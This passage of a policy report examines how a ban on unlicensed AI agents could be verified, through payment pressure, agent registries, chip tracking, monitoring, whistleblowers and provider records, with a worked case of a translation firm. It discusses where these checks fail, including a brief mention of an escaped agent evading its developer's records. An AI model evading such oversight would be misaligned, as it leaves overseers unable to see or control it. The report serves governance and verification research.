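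This imbalance has lasted. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) concludes from a series of studies that criminals can cheaply get more accounts and servers, while ways to collect money remain scarce, slow to expand and subject to identity checks. The underlying reason for targeting payments, according to McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues in *Priceless*, is that abusive advertising makes no economic sense unless customers can buy something.

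The 2011 researchers proposed that Western banks refuse certain card payments to banks known to serve spammers. According to Computerwoche's *Want to stop junk email?*, they thought this blacklist could be updated faster than spammers could find new banks. In later work, researchers made hundreds of test purchases, and brand owners used the results to complain to Visa. Krebs on Security (2012), a cybercrime news site, reported that this approach might do more against such crime than stricter laws.

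The complaints had force because contracts between banks and card networks forbid merchants to sell anything that is illegal in the buyer's country. After a complaint, the network warns the merchant's bank that it could be fined, as Krebs on Security explains. The rule depends on the law in the buyer's country, so the merchant's government doesn't have to agree.

A ban on unlicensed agents could be enforced through the same contracts. If a manufacturer in a member state paid the translation firm by card, the sale would be illegal in the buyer's country, and the card network could press the firm's bank to drop the firm, even if the firm's government had refused to join. A test purchase identifies the bank that receives the money, and the buyer of a suspected counterfeit watch can also inspect the watch. But a test purchase of a translated manual doesn't show whether a person or an agent translated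 it.

The targets also adapted. McCoy (2016) describes rogue payment companies that built systems to reject investigators' test purchases while accepting real customers. A verifier whose test orders stopped going through might therefore wrongly conclude that illegal sales had ended. Virus Bulletin warned in 2011 that closing the three banks would not end spam, because spammers had recovered from serious setbacks before.

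Payment companies can also shut out people who have done nothing wrong. According to the digital-rights group EFF, card processors' blanket ban on online medicine sales excludes regulated pharmacies that require prescriptions. Rogue pharmacies keep their accounts by lying about what they sell. A payment company told to avoid unlicensed AI agents might drop small foreign translation firms as a precaution, including those that use only human translators.

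### Whether cryptocurrency has weakened this pressure

Cryptocurrency lets some criminals take payments without a merchant's bank. *Spams meet Cryptocurrencies* (2019) examines emails that threaten to expose people unless they pay in bitcoin. It notes that traditional spammers had to run credible websites and find banks willing to take their payments. An extortionist paid in bitcoin does not need a website or a bank.

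But a victim of extortion pays however the sender demands, while a manufacturer can choose another translator. Cryptocurrency therefore weakens the pressure most when the payer has little choice or when both sides prefer it, as when one agent buys data from another. It has the least effect when an ordinary business wants to pay by card or bank transfer. The translation firm is paid by ordinary businesses, so member states' banks would still have some leverage over it even if its agent paid for glossary searches in USDC.

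Stablecoin issuers can also apply pressure by freezing tokens, but at least one target has tried to avoid further freezes. FATF describes a Cambodian financial group that laundered at least $4 billion between August 2021 and January 2025. After an issuer froze more than $29 million in one of its wallets, the group launched its own dollar stablecoin and marketed it as immune to freezing. The loss evidently mattered to the group, but others may not accept the new coin, and FATF gives no figures for its use.

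### Takedowns and sanctions

A takedown removes a service, for example by seizing its domain name, but the service can return quickly. In December 2018, authorities seized 15 domains belonging to attack-for-hire sites, which charge a fee to knock a target offline by flooding it with traffic. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) found that within three days, one of the sites had a new domain that ranked among the million most popular. Somebody had registered that domain six months earlier and left it unused until the seizure.

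*Assessing the Aftermath* (2025) reviews almost a decade of action against these sites. Earlier operations considerably reduced activity, but the effect was often brief because customers moved to other sites. Online adverts in the UK warned people searching for such attacks that the attacks were illegal, but the apparent effect disappeared shortly after the adverts stopped.

One case in the same review produced more lasting evidence. An investigation that began with a site operator's Cloudflare account, which was linked to his Google account, led to his arrest in 2018. Although his business was illegal, he used companies that answer police requests. Records like these are more useful for verification than a seized domain because they can identify a person.

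Sanctions had a more lasting effect on Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency mixer. A mixer pools many people's deposits and lets them withdraw the money to new addresses, which hides who paid whom. The US government sanctioned Tornado Cash in August 2022 but couldn't switch it off, because it runs on smart contracts that nobody can alter. Daily deposits still fell by about 83%, according to *On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy* (2022). The company that had processed the most Tornado Cash transactions on Ethereum stopped processing them.

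Some users continued to make deposits after the sanctions began. From then until 1 October 2022, 487 addresses deposited about $62.6 million. Only 75 of these addresses had made deposits before the sanctions. The other 412 may have belonged to new users, or to existing users who had changed addresses.

*The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (2025) followed the mixer on three blockchains until June 2025 and found that activity stayed low for years. It did not recover after the US government lifted the sanctions in March 2025. The researchers attribute this to legal and reputational damage, which affected use even on a blockchain with little American infrastructure.

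The mixer may have been unusually vulnerable because it hides each user among the others, so it works less well once law-abiding users leave. An attack-for-hire site doesn't depend on other customers in this way. Deposits also don't show what former users did next. A second mixer in the 2022 study had almost no activity in July and only a tiny increase after the sanctions, so few former users seem to have moved there, but others may have found different ways to hide payments.

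A host abroad is probably more like the attack-for-hire site, since one server can replace another. Sanctions on the translation firm's host might scare away the host's law-abiding customers, but the firm could still run its agent on its own computer. The host's other customers would lose their supplier, and the verifier could no longer hope to persuade the host to report.

### Refusing agents that are not registered

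Under a more ambitious proposal, services would refuse unregistered agents, so operators would have to register to keep access. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose a registry that would tie each agent to an identified legal person. They discuss registration as a condition of taking part in the economy, and argue that organisations should admit only registered agents.

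Whether an operator would register depends on what refusal costs. Suppose V is the yearly value to the operator of the services that refuse unregistered agents, d is the chance that those services recognise its agent and C is the yearly cost of registration. The operator gains by registering if:

d × V > C

If V is $10,000 and C is $1,000, registration pays when d is above 10%. If services recognise the agent only 2% of the time, staying unregistered costs the operator an average of $200 a year, much less than the fee. As more services join, V rises and more operators have a reason to register, so registration could spread without a government finding each operator. But if services can't recognise the agent at all, registration won't be worthwhile however many of them join.

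The calculation applies only to agents that can register. A prohibited agent can't register, so refusing it can only keep it out or give its operator a reason to disguise it.

Detections would still be more informative if lawful operators registered their agents. In the earlier example, a website received visits from 60 agents that signed their requests and 40 that didn't, of which 30 were lawful and 10 prohibited. If the site recognised an unsigned visitor as an agent, there would be a 25% chance (10 in 40) that it was prohibited. If refusal led 27 of the 30 lawful agents to register and sign, that chance would rise to 77% (10 in 13). The site would be no better at spotting agents, but a verifier would waste less time on lawful ones.

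Services also need a reason to turn away business. A shop that refuses an unregistered agent may lose the sale to a competitor that accepts it. Large American banks already block outside agents from customers' accounts, presumably because a mistake could be expensive. A website selling socks would lose much less from a mistake, so it would probably refuse agents only if a law required it to or made it liable for what they did.

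Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that participants outside the framework are a limit of their design, and list empirical validation as an open question. They also predict that unregistered agents that copy themselves and the lack of legal controls will probably cause broad economic instability if governments act too slowly. No agent registry has yet operated at a large enough scale to test the prediction or the remedy.

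Some of the burden would fall on people who don't use agents. A service that can't tell an agent from a person might ask every visitor for proof of identity. Japan's action against Binance had a similar effect on a smaller scale, since customers had to verify their identity again before using the Japanese service. People might not want to identify themselves before reading about an illness or a political party.

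Some lawful operators would be unable to register. A student whose country has no register would have to apply abroad, and might be refused. Countries have no system for recognising each other's agent identities, so a company working in several regions might have to register separately in each. Services could come to deal only with agents from their own bloc, which would give countries outside the agreement a reason to build services for the agents those services refuse.

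Refusal would also push some activity to where a verifier can't see it. Something similar happened in India, where a significant share of cryptocurrency trading moved to unregistered offshore service providers after the government introduced a 1% tax on transfers in 2022. The analyses showing this came from regulated Indian businesses, which had reason to dislike the tax, but Nigeria's restrictions on banks had a similar effect.

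Refusing unregistered agents could leave member states with fewer violations but much less evidence of those that remain. Suppose 100 operators are breaking a ban, and 60 of them use at least one participating service. When those services start refusing unregistered agents, 20 of the 60 operators give up, 30 move to services that don't take part while still selling to customers in member states, and 10 stay by passing their agents off as people. The number of operators breaking the ban falls to 80, but only 10 of them still use a participating service, so the share using one drops from 60% to 12.5%.

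## What other evidence would have to fill the gap?

A verifier also needs evidence that doesn't depend on which services agents use. The two fullest studies of how to get it are by Scher and Thiergart and by Baker and colleagues. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements and reports that many policies recur across them, so the two studies probably cover most of the existing ideas.

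Both studies give little or no role to detecting AI agents where they act. Baker and colleagues say public information might reveal a banned deployment by its economic, scientific or military effects. They list this among 15 supplementary methods, which they consider unreliable because they are too narrow or too easy to evade, and warn that the effects may appear only after the harm is done. Scher and Thiergart think such effects could show roughly how capable a country's AI is, but that this approach could easily miss AI used for hacking or AI research.

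### Counting chips

Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips, so new chips are fairly easy to track. Scher and Thiergart propose that countries declare where their chips are. Inspectors would then visit the data centres, check a random sample of chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. They think governments could set up the registry and inspections within a year if they wanted an agreement badly enough.

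Servers around the world could also locate chips by timing the chips' replies. Inspectors would then need less access, but the method would take two to four years to develop. Each chip would have to protect a secret key, since anyone who extracted it could make the chip appear to be elsewhere.

Millions of chips are already in use, and Scher and Thiergart know of no central record of them. They think a state that already had the chips could probably hide a cluster of 5,000, so they would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centres. Baker and colleagues also favour tracking, but suggest exempting people who own only a few chips, which would include the translation firm, since it needs one server at most.

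### Checking what the chips do

A count shows where chips are but not what they are doing. Baker and colleagues would have the owner of a large cluster declare how it was used, such as which model it trained and on what data. They describe three technical ways to test the declaration:

- **Security features inside the chips.** Each chip runs only approved system software, which keeps a record of its work. This gives the most detailed view, but the verifier has to trust chips that the other side may have designed or tampered with.
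- **Network taps.** Separate devices copy a random sample of the data passing between chips, and the verifier checks whether it fits the declared work. The most thorough taps would require manufacturers to redesign some of the hardware around the chips.
- **Sensors.** The verifier repeats random parts of the declared work on a small cluster that both sides trust. It then measures how much power the original chips used. If they used far more than the declared work needs, they were probably doing something else as well.

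None of the three is ready. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined owner could get around them all until research and engineering advance substantially. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) is a later attempt to check declared work and find undeclared work on known clusters.

Even good sensors would have a margin of error. If sensors on a cluster of 10,000 chips were accurate to 1%, the owner could hide the work of about 100 chips, which could run many agents.

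Scher and Thiergart suggest a simpler check that could use existing technology. Inspectors would limit how fast data can move between groups of, say, 128 chips. Training a large model across many groups would then be too slow, but each group could still run a trained model and produce text. This check suits a limit on training, but it would not help enforce a restriction on agents, because agents work by running a trained model.

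### People who know about a violation

Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology, and Scher and Thiergart think governments could start both within a year. Baker and colleagues consider them the quickest methods to set up but are unsure how well they would work.

An employee in a country with heavy surveillance may be unable to send a report safely. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest that companies regularly send relevant staff to an office that the verifier secures. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so the employer couldn't tell who had reported something. Employees could also say whether their employer's declarations about their own work were true. An employee who doesn't intend to report a violation may still reveal one by giving an inconsistent answer in an interview.

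These methods work best when many people know about the project. The developers' papers list 287 contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Gemini. A government could limit a secret project to a few carefully chosen people, and automation may reduce the number needed. The translation firm has four people, who all share the profits.

Intelligence agencies can work without the other side's cooperation, so they are especially useful for monitoring countries outside an agreement. Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. But other governments may find such evidence hard to check, and few agencies would spend much effort investigating a firm that translates manuals.

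### Why deployment is harder to verify than training

Developers usually train a frontier model in one or a few data centres, but copies of the finished model can run in many places.

Keeping the weights in a monitored data centre would let a verifier account for every copy. Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of this as medium and estimate that it would take one to five years. The data centre's security would have to stop even the host government from taking a copy.

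The verifier would also have to check how each copy is used. They suggest using a classifier that flags prohibited content in the model's inputs and outputs, which they expect to add less than 10% to the cost of running the model. They think it could miss many violations and still be useful, because a serious violation would probably involve many requests and the verifier needs to catch only one. As with detection by websites, this works only if the misses are fairly independent.

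It is also hard to tell from a request's content whether the agent that sent it has a licence. For example, a request to translate a water pump manual looks the same whether or not the agent is licensed.

Baker and colleagues think network taps and security features in chips might be able to verify even small deployments of frontier models. They doubt that sensors could, because of the margin of error. They also doubt that whistleblowers and interviews could, because so few people need to be involved.

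*Beyond Training* (2026), which rates ways to govern AI models in use, gives services a larger role. It rates five methods as "levers" for an agreement between several countries. One method is signing tool calls, the requests a model makes to outside software. If countries recognised each other's signatures, a service in one could check a request from an agent in another. Another is monitoring models that run across borders, since cooperating governments could see activity that no single regulator can. The translation firm's agent would send no signed requests, and its government wouldn't share what it saw.

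### Records held by developers and model providers

A company that runs a model for customers can record each request and reply, with the account and time. These records can be very detailed for an agent because its software usually sends the model what the agent has just read and the result of its last action. An investigator could use them to follow a job step by step, although they might not show who gave the agent its instructions.

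According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), many AI companies already monitor how people use their models, for instance to detect attempts to make biological weapons. It is unclear how complete this monitoring is, or whether it would stay reliable as models improve. Baker and colleagues add that some prominent companies let customers opt out of having any of their data kept.

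Outsiders have little access to these records. In the 2026 incidents, METR saw OpenAI's transcripts because the company allowed it to, and California obtained information by subpoena. Neither route would give a foreign verifier regular access.

Baker and colleagues describe how a verifier could check a company's records without receiving all of them. The company calculates a hash of each record, a short code that changes if the record changes, and gives the hashes to the verifier. The verifier picks some at random, and the company must keep the matching records for later tests. If the company alters one of these records, it will no longer match its hash. But the company could leave some records out from the start. The verifier would then have to find the missing work by other means, such as measuring power use, and a few agents' requests would be too small to notice.

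How long companies keep the records also matters. To protect privacy, Baker and colleagues suggest that a few days might be enough when nothing looks wrong. But most of OpenAI's 2026 incidents came to light only after months, when such records would already have been gone. Baker and colleagues estimate that keeping data for a month adds roughly 0.02% to the cost of processing it with a large model, so keeping it for a year would add about 0.2%. Confidentiality is a bigger obstacle than cost, because the data could include medical records or state secrets.

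### Which evidence reaches which rule-breaker

The entries in this table are judgements, since neither study compares its methods this way.

| Evidence | State | Company | Individual | Agent outside its developer's control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Large hidden clusters | Large hidden clusters | No | No, if it uses chips already counted |
| Monitoring what chips do | Large undeclared uses, if it cooperates | Large undeclared uses on monitored chips | Rarely | Perhaps, on its developer's chips |
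| Inspections | Yes, if it lets inspectors in | Yes, in a member state | Rarely | Mostly after someone has noticed it |
| Intelligence gathering | Yes | Sometimes | Rarely | Sometimes |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Yes, if enough people know | Yes, but less so in a small firm | Rarely | Yes, if staff have noticed it |
| Developers' and providers' records | Only if it uses an outside provider | If it uses an outside provider | If they use an outside provider | Yes, while it uses its developer's systems |
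| Detection at the point of action | Mainly by its targets | Yes, if it needs participating customers or banks | Often, if they are careless | Yes, if a service it uses notices |

The methods that work best against a state mostly depend on the size of its operation or the number of people involved, so they may work less well against an individual, who may have one computer and no colleagues. A model provider's records could help with all four kinds of rule-breaker, but the first three would leave no such records if they used a downloaded model. An escaped agent could also stop leaving records with its developer by moving to a model running somewhere else.

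### A small agent on private hardware

Most of these methods would miss a small agent that runs a downloaded model on its owner's computer. It uses too little computing power for a chip count or a sensor to reveal it, no provider keeps records of it, and perhaps only one person knows what it does. Whether this gap is serious depends on the purpose of the agreement.

One view is that an agreement aimed at the most capable AI systems can work despite this gap. Scher and Thiergart point out that whoever has the most computing power will tend to have the most capable AI, so it may be enough to monitor those with large amounts of computing power. Baker and colleagues doubt that governments can permanently prevent violations that need only a fixed amount of computing. They would use verification to oversee the newest AI abilities, so that governments can understand them and prepare defences before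 they spread.

Watching everyone would also be very intrusive. Baker and colleagues calculate that 100 high-end gaming cards have as much computing power as 33 of Nvidia's H100 chips, so a verifier that tried to account for every few dozen AI chips would also have to make sure that nobody had secretly assembled a hundred gaming cards.

The opposing view is that small deployments can be dangerous too. Baker and colleagues themselves say a frontier model may not have to run on a large scale to do harm. Scher and Thiergart say that if small models became capable enough to pose catastrophic risks, governments might have to monitor even laptops, but they think bringing all consumer hardware under a governance authority is probably infeasible.

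The gap is likely to grow. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by about two-thirds each year. If the computing needed to run such a model fell as fast, matching a model that needs 64 chips today would take about seven in two years, few enough to fit in a single server.

The first view is reasonable for an agreement about frontier models, if developers keep the weights secure and governments use the delay to prepare. It doesn't work for a ban on unlicensed agents, because the translation firm's agent breaks that ban even if its abilities are modest. Most violations of a rule like that could be cases these methods miss.

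### What detection can still contribute

Detection by participating services can't fill this gap alone, but it can make the other evidence more useful.

Detecting agents where they act can help a verifier decide where to look. Baker and colleagues recommend responding to unclear evidence in steps, starting with a request for clarification and then a focused investigation. If these steps don't resolve the matter, the verifier could ask for more intrusive checks or even a temporary shutdown of computing clusters. A website's report that a visitor was probably an agent is too unclear to justify a penalty, but it could justify a request for clarification.

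Detection can also test what a licensed operator declares. If an operator says its agents made 10,000 purchases last month, but participating shops recorded 14,000 signed purchases from them, the declaration is false regardless of what the agents bought elsewhere. If those shops recorded only 6,000, the verifier learns much less, because the agents may have made the other 4,000 purchases at other shops. Incomplete coverage is therefore less of a problem for catching an operator that understates its activity than for confirming an honest declaration.

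After an incident, investigators can match a service's records with a developer's, as Hugging Face and OpenAI did in July. They can do this even if the service didn't recognise the visitor as an agent at the time, provided it kept the times, addresses and account names.

Finally, detection can make evasion harder and force evaders to rely on people who might expose them. Baker and colleagues give the example of a state that builds a data centre underwater to hide it from satellites. Few companies know how to do this, and someone who works for one of them might talk. Similarly, an operator that avoids participating banks may need a helper or an unusual payment company, and either could become a witness.

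### Following up a flag on the translation firm

Suppose manufacturers in a member state ask new suppliers to register on a shared website that takes part in detection. The website has 2,000 small translation suppliers, 20 of which use unlicensed agents. It flags 60% of those 20 and wrongly flags 5% of the others. Of the 111 flagged suppliers, 12 use unlicensed agents and 99 do not, so a flagged supplier such as the translation firm has about an 11% chance of using one.

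The verifier passes the list to the member state's authorities, who check the manufacturers' purchase records. The firm states on its website that its four owners do all the translation. According to the records, it delivered 40 manuals of about 20,000 words each in a month, or 800,000 words in total. If one person can translate 3,000 words a day, four people could translate about 250,000 in 21 working days.

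Baker and colleagues suggest similar sanity checks for AI companies, such as asking whether a company would really use $1 billion worth of computing on weather simulations. The mismatch doesn't prove that the firm uses an agent. It may hire freelancers, or its owners may correct machine translations, which the ban might allow.

Suppose the same check raises doubts about nine of the 12 suppliers that use agents and three of the 99 that don't. The authorities then have 12 suppliers to investigate, and nine of them (75%) are using unlicensed agents. The two checks have missed 11 of the original 20 suppliers that use agents, and neither covers suppliers that never registered on the website.

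The authorities write to the firm and ask who does its translations. The firm can ignore the letter, but the manufacturer that bought the manuals is in the member state. The authorities can ask the manufacturer for the firm's emails and drafts, and for the name of anyone at the firm its staff have spoken to. If the evidence is strong enough, they can order the manufacturer to stop buying from the firm.

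The verifier can also judge how the member state responded. Baker and colleagues suggest that a government might reasonably be expected to notice violations on its territory before an international verifier does, and that failing to report them could indicate complicity. If the authorities had held the website's list for a year without writing to anyone on it, the verifier would have reason to doubt that the state was keeping its promise, even if the translation firm turned out to employ a dozen freelancers.
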